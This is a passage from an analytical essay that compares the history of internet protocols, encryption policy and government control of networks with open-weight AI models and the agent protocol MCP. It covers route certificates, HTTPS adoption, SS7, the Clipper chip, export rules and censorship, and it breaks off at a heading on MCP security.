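Route-origin certificates are a more complicated case because a network can have less incentive to adopt them when other networks already have. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed statement naming the network that may announce it, and other networks reject announcements that contradict the statement. If YouTube had published such a statement in 2008 and PCCW Global had been checking announcements against it, PCCW Global would have rejected Pakistan Telecom's route instead of passing it on.

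Publishing a statement takes little effort and protects the network that does it. A network that rejects routes mostly protects others, and it may cut off its own customers if someone has made a mistake in a certificate. Such a mistake caused a national outage in North Korea while the country was introducing certificates for its four IPv4 routes. A small network whose carrier already rejects false routes also gets most of the protection without rejecting them itself.

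The adoption figures fit that account. *Routing security in APAC* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific address registry APNIC, found that 60.3% of IPv4 routes worldwide had a valid certificate in February 2026, but only 26.6% of its measurement points were on networks that rejected invalid routes. According to APNIC, operators put off checking routes because they feared losing legitimate traffic.

### How HTTPS became normal

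Unlike DNSSEC, HTTPS protected a website's visitors as soon as the site adopted it, whatever other websites did, because browsers had supported encrypted connections since the 1990s. In the formula, *s* was close to zero, but adoption stalled because *c* was larger than *p* for most sites. Certificates cost money and were hard to install. Online shops used HTTPS because the payment card industry required it, but the owner of a recipe site had little reason to adopt it.

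Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with spreading HTTPS:

- Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that opened in 2015, issued certificates free of charge and automated the installation, which reduced *c*.
- Browsers began to warn people about unencrypted sites. From July 2018 Chrome labelled all of them "Not secure", so a site that did nothing started to look disreputable.
- The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016, whether or not each agency thought it worthwhile.

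The three came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed. The warnings must have mattered a good deal, because half of the most popular sites still defaulted to HTTP in 2017, after Let's Encrypt had opened and the federal deadline had passed. Chrome users have since loaded well over 90% of pages through HTTPS, according to Google.

The warnings worked because a few companies make nearly all the browsers. No one could order the owners of millions of websites to install certificates, but Google could change what most of their visitors saw. The format of HTTPS certificates, X.509, comes from the OSI family of standards and is one of the few parts of that family still in wide use.

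### Progress on routes

The share of internet routes with route-origin certificates grew quickly in 2026. A majority of IPv4 routes had them for the first time in May 2024, according to NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024). In October 2026, IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026) reported that coverage had risen from 54% to 70% in a year. The 54% figure may be slightly low, since *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (2025) put coverage at almost 60% in December 2025.

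China accounted for part of the increase. *China Rolls out the ROAs*, by the internet traffic monitoring company Kentik, reports that coverage of Chinese routes rose from 4% to 81% within a few months of April 2026. The national registry published certificates for the country's large carriers in bulk, and one file came to cover nearly 20,000 entries. South Korea still had almost no coverage.

A repeat of the YouTube mistake suggests that the certificates help. In June 2026 India ordered a temporary block on the messaging app Telegram, and the carrier Rcom announced Telegram's addresses so it could discard the traffic. The route leaked abroad, as Pakistan's had. Kentik (2026) found that the leak disrupted Telegram for only a portion of users worldwide, and attributed this partly to networks that rejected the invalid route. OONI, which tracks internet censorship, gives the same explanation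 but bases it on Kentik's analysis. Only about a quarter of measurement points reject invalid routes, but the networks that do include many of the largest carriers. Kentik finds that invalid routes now rarely reach more than a third of the internet.

But the certificates confirm only which network a route starts from. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) describes a series of attacks that began on 10 June with false claims to own thirteen blocks of Chinese addresses. From 19 July the false announcements named the rightful Chinese carrier as the owner but invented a link between it and another network. Such a route passes a certificate check because the named owner is correct. At one point the forged paths covered 1,294 blocks belonging to China Mobile. The attackers changed their method while Chinese carriers were getting their certificates, which may be a coincidence.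 Engineers have designed ways to check the rest of the path, but few networks use them.

### Would a carrier-run network have been safer?

A closed network would probably have been more secure in some ways. On an X.25 network, the carrier knew which line a call came from and could supply the caller's address itself, so addresses were much harder to forge. The switches also kept a record of each call. An operator with a full list of customers could disconnect anyone who misbehaved, whereas Nottingham points out that each participant in an open system sees only part of what the others have done.

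A case from 1986 shows how much this helped. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at a laboratory in Berkeley, California, discovered an intruder after noticing a 75-cent error in the accounts. The man was in Hanover and was reaching California over the West German carrier's X.25 network and an American one called Tymnet. He went on to break into military computers and sold what he found to the KGB. The carriers' networks did not keep him out, because his calls were valid and the weaknesses were in the computers he called. Their records allowed them to trace him, but it took most of a year, and Stoll had to plant fake military documents to keep him connected long enough.

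Obscurity also gave some protection, but only until someone learned how the network worked. In the late 1980s a teenager broke into several computers at AT&T. Bellovin thought the company had been lucky, because most of its machines were connected by Datakit, a proprietary network that the intruder did not know how to exploit.

The best evidence of what carriers would have built is Signalling System No. 7 (SS7), a protocol they did build. It sets up telephone calls, delivers text messages and tracks the location of mobile phones. The CCITT, the committee behind X.25, standardised it in 1980. Only telephone companies could connect to it, and its designers assumed that they would all be honest.

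When you take your phone abroad, the foreign network notifies your carrier over SS7 that you have arrived, and your carrier forwards your calls and texts there. SS7 had no way to verify these notices, so anyone with access to the system could claim to have your phone and receive your texts. Internet networks made much the same mistake when they accepted Pakistan Telecom's false claim to be the route to YouTube.

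In 2008 the German researcher Tobias Engel showed that someone with SS7 access could locate a phone from its number alone. In 2014 Engel and another researcher, Karsten Nohl, separately showed how to intercept calls and texts. Criminals used the technique in January 2017 to intercept the codes that German banks texted to their customers, and emptied some of the customers' accounts. SS7 had once connected only a small group of state monopolies, but by then hundreds of mobile operators had joined, and some rented out their access to other firms.

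The carriers were slow to fix SS7. Many installed filters after 2014, but their customers remained exposed to weaknesses in other countries' networks. Diameter, the protocol that replaced SS7 in 4G networks, kept much of the old trust between operators. Closed membership did give regulators identifiable companies to regulate. In 2025, seventeen years after Engel's first demonstration, Britain's regulator, Ofcom, banned operators from renting out the network addresses that attackers had been using.

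A carrier-run network might also have been safer because there would have been less to steal. Nottingham describes the telephone and postal systems as reliable but limited, with services that change very little. If every new service had needed a carrier's approval, there would have been fewer online banks for criminals to target.

### What openness itself made worse

The example of SS7, a telephone signalling system, suggests that the internet lacked security checks mainly because its designers assumed everyone on the network was trustworthy. Small groups who knew one another built both systems, and both kept relying on that assumption after they grew beyond those groups. Closed membership may even encourage this mistake, because it makes trust seem reasonable for longer.

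Other failures came from haste and convenience. Berkeley's predictable starting numbers did not follow the TCP specification, though following it exactly would not have stopped the attack. Code Red, a costly worm of 2001, exploited a bug in Microsoft's web server, a closed product for which Microsoft had already released a patch.

Slow repair has more to do with the number of independent operators than with openness. The telephone companies were a closed group and still took years to protect SS7, because no single company could change it for the rest. Repairs went fastest where one organisation could act for many, as WhatsApp did with encryption, Google with browser warnings and China's registry with route certificates.

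Openness did make routing less secure. BGP's predecessor, the Exterior Gateway Protocol, allowed outlying networks to exchange routes only with a central core. Bellovin judged it reasonably secure for that reason, but said it "couldn't possibly work for today's Internet", where any two networks may connect. BGP allows those connections, which also gives attackers many more places from which to announce a false route.

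Unwanted email is the security problem most clearly caused by the internet's openness, and authentication cannot stop it. A spammer can register a meaningless domain, sign every message correctly and pass all the checks. A fraudster can do the same with paypa1.com, spelled with the numeral one, and hope that people read it as PayPal. Bellovin predicted in 2004 that authentication would fail to stop spam because it proves who sent a message but not that the recipient wants it. Most people want to receive email from strangers, so a mail system that accepted only approved senders would be much less useful.

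## What did open networks cost governments in control, and how much did they win back?

An email system with no central operator lets strangers write to you, but it also leaves a government with no operator to contact when it wants to stop a sender. In Carl Sunshine's 1989 comparison, the internet's military designers put robustness first, while the designers of public data networks put accountability first. Putting accountability first suited governments because they could exert control through the carrier.

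### What a carrier could do that a router could not

An X.25 carrier could use its records of each call to bill either the caller or the recipient. It could also put customers in a closed group whose members could call only one another, or refuse to set up a call. In most of Europe the carrier was part of the state, so a ministry that wanted a line tapped or cut off dealt with public employees.

An internet router keeps no record of the packets it forwards, and a packet's source address may be false. *Making the Unaccountable Internet* (2022), a history of the early ARPANET, finds that the network's engineers often defined the goal of networking by contrast with "accounting" and "accountability", though they kept changing what they meant by those words.

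Companies still sold internet connections and knew their customers' names, but no company had to approve a conversation, and none could identify the people at both ends of it. Governments have spent more than thirty years looking for other ways to control conversations and identify the people in them.

### The Clipper chip

Encryption threatened to make even ordinary wiretaps useless. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that scrambled telephone calls with DES, the standard cipher of the time. Matt Blaze, then a new researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that American officials worried that criminals would use it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and designs codes for the government, hurriedly designed an alternative. AT&T agreed to switch to it, and the government agreed to buy many of the new devices at over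 $1,000 each.

On 16 April 1993, the White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993) announced the alternative, a microchip called Clipper that used a secret cipher designed by the NSA. The cipher's keys were 80 bits long, compared with 56 for DES, so an attacker trying every key would have about 17 million times as many to try.

Each Clipper chip had a serial number and its own permanent key. The government kept a copy of that key in two parts, each with a different agency, an arrangement called key escrow. At the start of a call the chip sent a short coded field containing its serial number and a locked copy of the key for that conversation. To listen in, the police would:

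1. Obtain a court order and record the scrambled call.
2. Read the chip's serial number from the coded field.
3. Take the serial number and the court order to both agencies, and collect the two parts of the chip's key.
4. Combine the parts, unlock the key for the conversation and decrypt the recording.

The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) confirmed that the two key holders would be the national standards institute and an office of the Treasury. Both answered to the same president as the FBI.

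### The government's case

Courts had authorised wiretaps for decades, and the White House said Clipper would preserve this power without extending it. Buyers would get stronger encryption than most products offered, and nobody had to use it. The government let a panel of outside cryptographers examine the secret cipher, and they found no serious weakness.

The obvious objection was that criminals would avoid a telephone the police could tap. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer, replied in Wired in 1994, arguing in a passage recorded by Elon University that the public telephone system would remain safe from terrorists and organised crime as long as legitimate businesses used key escrow. His argument had some merit, because a scrambler is useless unless the person at the other end has a compatible one. If businesses all bought Clipper, criminals using another system would have few people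 to call securely. Baker also dismissed people who distrusted the agencies holding the keys. According to *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)*, a university course page, he called their reasoning the "revenge of people who couldn't go to Woodstock" because they had too much trigonometry homework.

### Why Clipper failed

AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the Clipper chip. A programmed chip cost $26, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*, while software could encrypt data at almost no extra cost on a computer the buyer already had. Buyers would have to pay for a chip that benefited the government, and multicast broadcasting had a similar split between those who paid and those who benefited.

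In 1994 Blaze discovered that users could keep the strong cipher without giving the police a usable key. The New York Times reported the discovery on its front page. Blaze doubts that even a sounder design would have survived, because the hardware was expensive and keeping everyone's keys in one database was dangerous.

Foreign customers had even less reason to buy a product whose keys the US government held. In June 1993, an American software trade group counted 143 foreign encryption products on the market and 133 American ones. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired President Clinton's committee on encryption, recalled the mood in late 1997 as "The horses [are] out of the barn". In *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people from government, industry and campaign groups, and concluded that the policy failed because it threatened exports.

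This evidence is not ideal because it comes from eleven people recalling events from more than twenty years earlier. One of them, the NSA's Richard George, gave the credit to court rulings and public anger. Baker thought industry's claim about foreign buyers had never received much scrutiny, even though each country could have held its own keys. "Nobody relies on [the] NSA for market studies," he said.

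The order of events supports Jarvis and Martin, though. In 1996 the Clinton administration proposed that private companies hold the keys, and let firms export stronger products if they promised to build the system. More than fifty companies joined an alliance to work on it. In May 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse the idea, and in October the European Commission rejected it. The administration gave up on the plan around that time.

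### Export limits and the Bernstein case

Americans could use any encryption they liked in the United States, but the law classed it as a munition and required a licence to export it. For most of the 1990s, the government readily licensed only products with 40-bit keys, which were weak even then. Many manufacturers did not want to make two versions, so they sold the weak one to Americans as well.

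The rules were much less effective against individuals. Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free encryption program, in 1991, and it was soon available around the world. Customs officers investigated for three years before prosecutors dropped the matter. Another engineer, Phil Karn, asked to export a disk containing source code printed in a cryptography textbook. The State Department refused, although the book itself had already sold more than 1,500 copies overseas. In 1997 PGP's supporters used this distinction between print and disk to ship its code to Europe in printed volumes, which volunteers scanned back into computers.

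In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, the security engineer Alec Muffett cites cryptography as one precedent for his view that AI companies cannot protect their weights. But unlike a company guarding its weights, PGP's author wanted people to copy his encryption software.

The NSA wasn't especially worried about PGP, which most people found too difficult to use. Baker told Jarvis and Martin that the agency would happily have let amateurs write encryption as long as no company making more than $10 million a year wrote it, because it expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit. By that standard the export rules worked for several years, even though anyone could download PGP.

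The best-known legal challenge came from Daniel Bernstein, who had devised an encryption method as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish his academic paper, his source code or his instructions in English. He sued in 1995 and won in the lower court, and in May 1999 an appeals panel agreed with him, two to one. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government had argued that code also operates a machine, but she thought this could not remove its protection as speech, especially under a licensing system with no firm deadline and no review by a court.

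In September 1999 Chief Judge Hug withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could hear the case (Hug 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). Before the panel could hear it, the government rewrote the export rules. From January 2000 companies could export mass-market products with strong encryption after a single review, and programmers could put open source code online if they notified the government. The appeals court sent the case back, and in 2003 the lower court ruled that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue (Brausch 2016, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, said that a government lawyer had promised not to enforce several parts of the rules. Law professor Peter Junger, another plaintiff, pointed out in a statement on LinuxSecurity that the leading decision protecting code as speech is therefore the one in his own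 appeal.

It is hard to tell how much the courts contributed to the change. McConnell remembered no briefing paper that treated the lawsuits as important, but he left the committee in 1997, two years before the appeals ruling. Commercial pressure had been building throughout the decade.

Blaze thinks the police lost little. In 2010 American investigators reported 3,194 wiretaps, encountered encryption in six and got the evidence in all six. WhatsApp and smartphone makers later turned on strong encryption by default, and Baker maintains that the harm the NSA predicted is only now arriving. The old limits also did some harm. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted the weak encryption of the 1990s, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using it.

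### A wiretap law that worked

In October 1994, while Clipper was selling poorly, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act. It required telephone companies to design their networks so that they could carry out court-ordered wiretaps, and authorised $500 million to help them adapt older equipment. In 2005 regulators extended the duty to broadband providers. The companies did not have to decrypt messages for which they had no key.

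This law applied to companies with licences, offices and equipment in the United States, so it did not depend on customers choosing a particular product. The companies complied. But unauthorised people can also use a wiretapping system. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the one in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about a hundred people, including the prime minister. In 2024, American officials discovered that Chinese hackers had broken into several large carriers, reportedly reaching the systems that handled court-ordered wiretaps.

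### Yahoo in France

In 2000 two French anti-racism groups sued Yahoo because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site. French law forbade displaying such items. Yahoo replied that its servers were in the United States, where the auctions were legal. It also said it could not tell which visitors were French, but the judge noticed that it was already showing those visitors advertisements in French.

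The judge appointed three experts, including Vint Cerf. They estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70% of French visitors from their internet addresses, and close to 90% if it also asked people for their nationality. In November the judge gave Yahoo three months to block them or pay 100,000 francs a day. Yahoo had a subsidiary in Paris with assets that a court could seize. In January 2001 it banned Nazi items from its auctions altogether, but said the ruling had not influenced the decision.

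One of the experts, Ben Laurie, published an apology calling the proposed filter inaccurate and easy to evade. He was right, but the court didn't need a perfect filter. Streaming services and gambling sites now routinely check visitors' locations and accept that some people will get around the checks.

### China's filters

President Clinton joked in March 2000 that controlling the internet in China would be like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. China had made the job easier by allowing only a few state-approved carriers to run connections to other countries. Filtering equipment on those connections can drop packets for forbidden addresses or answer a request for a banned domain name with a false address before the real answer arrives.

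In 2006, researchers at Cambridge University worked out how China blocked pages containing forbidden words. The filter sent both computers forged packets with a command to end the connection. If both computers ignored these packets, the page arrived normally. China exploited the same lack of checks on addresses and domain names that had helped criminals, so the internet's missing security made censorship easier.

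Besides filtering, China requires internet companies to hold licences and makes them liable for what their users post, so they employ large numbers of censors themselves. People can still reach blocked foreign sites through a virtual private network (VPN), which carries their traffic in encrypted form to a computer abroad, but many don't bother. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students at elite universities in Beijing free VPN access. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites unless the researchers encouraged them to. One would expect such students to be more curious about foreign news than most people.

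Yahoo complied with China's laws too. It gave the police information about an email account used by the journalist Shi Tao. In 2005 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for emailing details of a censorship order from that account to a website abroad. A company with staff and property in a country may have to obey its courts, whether they are enforcing a ban on Nazi souvenirs or prosecuting a journalist.

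### Domain names, payments and app stores

Democracies also put pressure on intermediaries. VeriSign, a company in Virginia, runs the registry for all .com addresses, so an American court can order it to take away a foreign site's name. From 2010, American officials used this method against sites selling counterfeit goods and pirated films. In February 2011 they seized mooo.com, a domain that many people shared, and for a few days some 84,000 sites, most of them innocent, displayed a notice about child pornography.

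Access providers can block sites as well. In 2011 an English court ordered BT to block a piracy site with a system the company had built to block images of child abuse. Brett Danaher and colleagues found that blocking only the Pirate Bay did not lead British users to buy more, but that blocking nineteen sites at once increased their use of paid services by roughly a tenth. Nottingham is right that determined users can avoid such blocks with a VPN or a different domain name server, but these results suggest that many users don't.

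Payments are an even narrower control point. In 2011 researchers bought goods advertised in spam and found that three banks handled the payments for 95% of them. When card companies began to close those accounts, the sellers had more trouble replacing a bank than a website. But cutting off payments works equally well without a court. In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks after it published American diplomatic cables, although no court had convicted it of anything.

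App stores have given governments a similar way to restrict software on phones. Apple removed VPN apps from its Chinese store in 2017. In 2021 Apple and Google withdrew a voting app made by allies of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, after Russia threatened to prosecute their local employees.

Nottingham thinks governments should regulate applications and particular companies, and leave the protocols alone. He has no objection in principle to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which targets a few named firms, but criticises Australia's online safety regulator for imposing duties on everyone on the internet as if they were all Facebook. He also worries that regulating the largest companies could secure their position by making it harder for smaller, more open rivals to replace them.

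### Three theories of control

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, predicted in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that businesses and governments would together make the internet easier to control. Many writers in the mid-1990s had expected it to escape national law. Lessig wrote that four things constrain behaviour: law, social norms, prices and architecture, which online means code. A password, for example, prevents you from reading a file that a law could only forbid you to read. People write this code and can change it, and Lessig wanted the public to debate those choices as it debates laws.

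David Post, another law professor, doubted that collective decisions about code would be better than many separate ones. Tim Wu pointed out in 2003 that programmers can also write code to avoid the law, as the designers of file-sharing networks did. American courts shut down Napster, which kept a central index of its users' songs. Its successors did away with the index, which left courts less to shut down.

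In *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), which opens with the Yahoo case, Jack Goldsmith and Wu argued that governments rarely need to reach a foreigner who publishes something, because they can put pressure on local intermediaries such as access providers, banks and search engines. Some material still gets through, as smuggled goods do, but making it harder to get is often enough. Their account fits most of the evidence above. It fits large countries best, since a global company might leave a small market rather than obey. It also assumes that the intermediary can do what the government asks, but a messaging company cannot hand over its users' conversations if it has no key to decrypt them.

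Laura DeNardis, in *The Global War for Internet Governance* (2014), studied the less visible institutions that assign addresses, run registries and set standards. She argued that disputes over politics, copyright and security increasingly take place through this infrastructure because that is where control is available. Private organisations make some of these decisions without the approval of voters or courts. Her approach can make almost any technical detail look like an exercise of power. *The myth of the decentralised internet*, a study of the routing protocol BGP, argues that technology alone cannot remove centralised control, and that institutions and everyday practices deserve as much attention. China's rapid adoption of route certificates, which depended on its national registry, supports that view.

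### New IP

In September 2019 the Chinese equipment maker Huawei proposed "New IP", which would have moved some control back into the protocol itself. Huawei presented it to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency whose standards branch, then called the CCITT, had rejected datagrams in 1975. Two Chinese carriers and a government ministry supported the proposal. Huawei said TCP/IP could not guarantee on-time delivery for uses such as remote surgery and was badly suited to connecting very different kinds of network.

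Critics thought the new design would give the network far more information about who was communicating and why. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that the design included a command to cut off all traffic to or from an address. Huawei replied that the proposal was purely technical and that such features would help stop attacks. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains TCP/IP, saw no need for a replacement and said engineers could extend the existing protocols to do the same things. The ITU did not adopt the plan.

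Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, thought the alarm over New IP was exaggerated, because a new protocol would have to overcome the installed base of TCP/IP whatever the ITU decided. IPv6 had far more support and still spread slowly. China also had little need for New IP at home, since it was already filtering the ordinary internet effectively.

### Firms and files

Governments mostly failed to restrict things that anyone could copy, such as the free encryption program PGP. They had much more success controlling identifiable companies and equipment within their borders. The export rules of the 1990s could not contain PGP, but they did keep strong encryption out of most commercial products for years. Controlling companies may therefore be enough for a government that is worried about what most people use, but it will not satisfy one that is worried about a few determined people.

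In February 2025 Apple stopped offering new users in Britain its strongest encryption for cloud storage, after the government had reportedly ordered it to provide access to customers' data. Ordinary customers lost a protection against both hackers and the police. Anyone who wanted to hide files from both could still download a free program and encrypt the files before uploading them to Apple.

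## How closely do open-weight models resemble open protocols?

A downloaded model can be useful even if nobody else uses it, just as a free encryption program can protect one person's files, whereas TCP/IP was useful only if the computer at the other end followed it too. Anyone who expects open-weight models to take over the market as TCP/IP did assumes that such differences don't matter much. The table compares protocols and weights on the points that mattered most in the standards battles.

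| Mechanism | Open protocols | Open-weight models | Effect on the forecast of an open victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network effects | Strong; both ends must follow the same rules | Weak; people can work together using different models | Against |
| Cost of the next version | A few engineers can write one | A new training run | Against |
| Who pays | Public agencies at first, later many companies | Usually one company for each model | Against |
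| Switching | Hard to do alone | Fairly easy to do alone | Could help either side |
| Improvement by users | Anyone may propose a change | Users improve their own copies, rarely the original | Against |
| Spread of fixes | Slow, because operators have to coordinate | Depends on each person with a copy | Slightly against |
| Recall | Old features fade as other people drop them | Impossible once copies are in circulation | None on market share, but models stay available |

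### Your model need not match mine

A law firm can draft a contract with a closed model, and its client can check the draft with an open-weight one. They exchange ordinary text, so neither needs to know which model the other uses. If their computers had used incompatible network protocols in 1985, the contract could not have passed between them without a gateway.

In Arthur's model of lock-in, each earlier adopter of an AI model would add almost no value for later ones, so an early lead would not become permanent. That removes a major reason to expect open-weight models to take over the market. It also makes today's closed leaders easier to displace and suggests that several models can coexist.

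Some weaker effects remain. A popular model attracts tools, tutorials and people who know its quirks. The company that runs a closed model can also learn from all its customers' requests, whereas requests to an open-weight model are scattered among the many organisations that run it. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) counts this among the disadvantages of open models.

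### Who pays for the next one?

Two engineers sketched the internet's routing protocol on napkins. Someone who dislikes a protocol can draft a replacement in an afternoon, and the hard part is persuading others to adopt it. With a model, most of the difficulty is in building it. Training a leading model takes a team of engineers, a vast collection of data, and thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

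Linux also took an enormous amount of work, but people could contribute it in small pieces, each useful as soon as it was added. A training run is harder to divide that way, and somebody has to commit the money in advance.

ARPA and the National Science Foundation paid for much of TCP/IP's early development. Public money has also supported a few open models, such as BLOOM, which researchers trained on a French state supercomputer. But Tan and colleagues observe that well-funded private companies did the initial training of all the strongest and most popular open models. In late May 2025, one version of Meta's Llama had about 6 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Pythia, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, had 900,000, and a version of the fully open OLMo had 29,000. Those figures are old and downloads measure use only roughly, but the gap is very large.

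A company that gives away its model weights has to earn its money elsewhere, and it can stop whenever releasing them no longer suits its business. People who already have the weights keep them, but they don't get the next version.

People adopted TCP/IP partly because the software was free and ran on computers they already owned. The weights of a large model may be free, but running it requires expensive hardware for as long as anyone uses it. Many businesses therefore pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model for them, which reduces its price advantage over a closed model.

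### Open as artefacts, closed as processes

In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) describe two customs that open-source software depends on. One is the pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers can merge into the version everyone shares. Intel and AMD, for example, keep adding support for their own chips to Linux, and all its users benefit. The other is the fork, in which someone takes the whole program in a new direction, as Apple did when it built the foundations of macOS partly from Berkeley's version of Unix.

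They argue that neither custom works for a model without its training data. An engineer outside Meta could fine-tune Llama 2, but could not have used it to build Llama 3. When Meta released Llama 3, anyone who wanted their changes in the new model had to make them again. Publishing the data would help, but somebody would often still have to pay for more training to find out whether a proposed change improved the model.

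Most open-weight models are therefore open only as finished products. A single company decides what the next version will be and when to release it. According to Tan and colleagues, the makers of the most powerful open models also disclose little about their data, computing budgets or testing.

TCP/IP succeeded even though its development process was closed, and its specification let outsiders write programs that worked with everyone else's. No published description of Llama would let outsiders do the same, and they would have little reason to, since other models don't have to be compatible with Llama.

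Outsiders do contribute a great deal to the software around the models. Addy Osmani, who co-chairs a conference for the publisher, told O'Reilly that "almost nobody I work with is tinkering with weights". Instead, the developers he knows constantly rewrite the surrounding software, including the model's instructions and memory. Much of that work is equally useful with a closed model, so it doesn't give open weights the advantage that Linux got from its contributors.

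### Switching, fixing and recalling

A business can change models without waiting for its customers or suppliers to do the same, which was seldom true of network protocols. The main obstacle to switching is that each provider has its own interface, so programs written for one may need extensive changes to work with another (Deutscher, 2026, *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools*). In October 2026 OpenAI donated a common format, Open Responses, to the foundation that looks after MCP. Because the format is based on OpenAI's own interface, it makes switching to or from OpenAI easier. If switching were easy, a good open-weight model could gain customers quickly and lose them just as quickly to a better closed model.

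Fixes reach customers fastest when one company runs the model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but, like a protocol designer, has no list of people using the old one. Open-weight models do avoid the collective-action problem that delayed DNSSEC, because someone who installs the corrected model gets the full benefit at once, whatever other people do. Careful users therefore have good reason to update, but anyone who finds the flaw useful will keep the old copy.

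Maintainers of a protocol can retire a bad feature, though slowly. *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (Delimarsky, 2026) normally requires an MCP feature to be marked as deprecated for at least twelve months before the maintainers may remove it. They can shorten this to ninety days if the feature poses an active security risk that can't be fixed another way. Removal doesn't delete anyone's software, but people who keep using an old feature eventually find that fewer systems work with their software.

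People can run a downloaded model even if nobody else uses it, so they face no comparable pressure to give it up. Meta's licence for Llama is revocable, according to Tan and colleagues, and losing it might persuade a bank to stop using the model, but it would not persuade a criminal. Weights are in this way even more permanent than protocols. That matters if "prevail" means being available to people who want to do harm, but it doesn't make open-weight models any more likely to win customers.

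### Linux, leaked Unix and dual-use goods

In some ways, open-weight models are more like open-source software than like protocols. Both programs and weights are files that anyone can copy and no one can recall. A business can build a product on either without worrying that a supplier will raise the price of access. Nobel and colleagues also accept that outsiders can search an open model for faults, as they search open-source code for bugs. But finding a fault in a model doesn't show what caused it, and without the training data, outsiders can only guess. Nobel and colleagues give the example of a model that overuses the word "delve", perhaps because of the formal Nigerian English in its training data.

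The comparison with Linux fails mainly because of differences in what a new version costs and how improvements are shared. Google's Chromium, the open-source program behind both Chrome and Microsoft's Edge, is a better match. Nobel and colleagues present it as a warning that one company can steer a market through code it gives away. Open-weight models could have the same future, with many users and very few people making decisions. But Microsoft has Chromium's source code and could develop it independently, which most users of an open-weight model could not do with the model.

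Muffett prefers the history of Unix as a comparison. AT&T let universities see the source code of its operating system under strict conditions, but people largely ignored them and passed copies around in secret. This went on for about twenty years, until Linux became a credible replacement around 1995 and most commercial versions of Unix died out. He concludes that trying to guard model weights is pointless and that an open strategy will eventually win.

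These are two separate predictions, and Unix supports the first better than the second. The secret copying of Unix shows how hard it is to contain a valuable file once many people have access to it. But Linux, a newly written program, drove out commercial Unix, and the leaked copies did not. People can also learn from source code how to write the next version, whereas someone who steals a set of weights can run the model without learning how to train its successor. Pirated music and films, another of Muffett's examples, have stayed easy to find, yet hundreds of millions of people pay for streaming.

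People who worry about misuse often compare powerful models to dual-use goods, such as chemicals or machine tools with both civilian and military uses. On this view, market share hardly matters, because one dangerous buyer is enough to cause harm. The comparison's main strength is that it captures this risk better than comparisons to protocols or Linux do. But it is misleading about supply, because a model can be copied a million times at almost no cost, while a shipment of centrifuges equips one buyer and inspectors can try to count the machines. The chips that run the model are much more like traditional dual-use goods than the weights are.

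### Why agent protocols are the better match

Protocols that connect AI agents to other software have the strong network effects that model weights lack. If ten AI applications each need a separate connection to each of a hundred tools, developers have to write a thousand connections. With a common protocol they write 110, one for each application and one for each tool. Every new tool that supports the protocol makes it more valuable to application developers, and every new application makes it more valuable to tool developers.

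A company that wants agents to use its accounting system can run an MCP server, a small program that lists the available tools and describes each one. When a user asks about unpaid invoices, the application shows the model these descriptions. The model picks a tool, the application sends the request to the server in a standard format, and the server returns the invoices. The server works the same way whether the model is open-weight or closed.

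Vint Cerf and Mallik Tatipamula of Ericsson also draw lessons from how the internet connects systems. *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, their article in Communications of the ACM, recommends common interfaces, separate layers and neutral governance, including an "IETF for AI" modelled on the Internet Engineering Task Force. Releasing weights is not among their recommendations.

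In July 2026 MCP's maintainers adopted a design similar to the datagrams of the 1970s. Each request now carries everything a server needs to answer it, so any copy of the server can respond. Before the change, a server had to keep a record of each conversation with an application, much as a switch kept a record of each virtual circuit. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) explains that this tied the application to one copy of the server and that a dropped connection lost the record.

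### How fast MCP has grown

Bucknall and colleagues make the most careful comparison between agent protocols and the internet's in their October 2026 paper, and they are impressed by how quickly MCP spread. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it in March 2025. By February 2026, about fifteen months after launch, there were over 70,000 potential MCP servers. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers.

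The figure comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), which started with 73,338 entries from public repositories. Stein removed duplicates, entries that no user had starred, and entries that were not working definitions of a server. This left 19,388 servers, which offered 177,436 tools. The word "potential" is important because some of these servers may have no users, and a published program is much easier to create than a connected computer was in 1985.

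Other evidence still points to very rapid growth. The protocol's maintainers reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated systems often download the same kit repeatedly, so this is not a count of users. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft all endorsed the July version, and few internet protocols had the support of so many rival companies within two years.

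### Has MCP repeated the internet's security mistakes?

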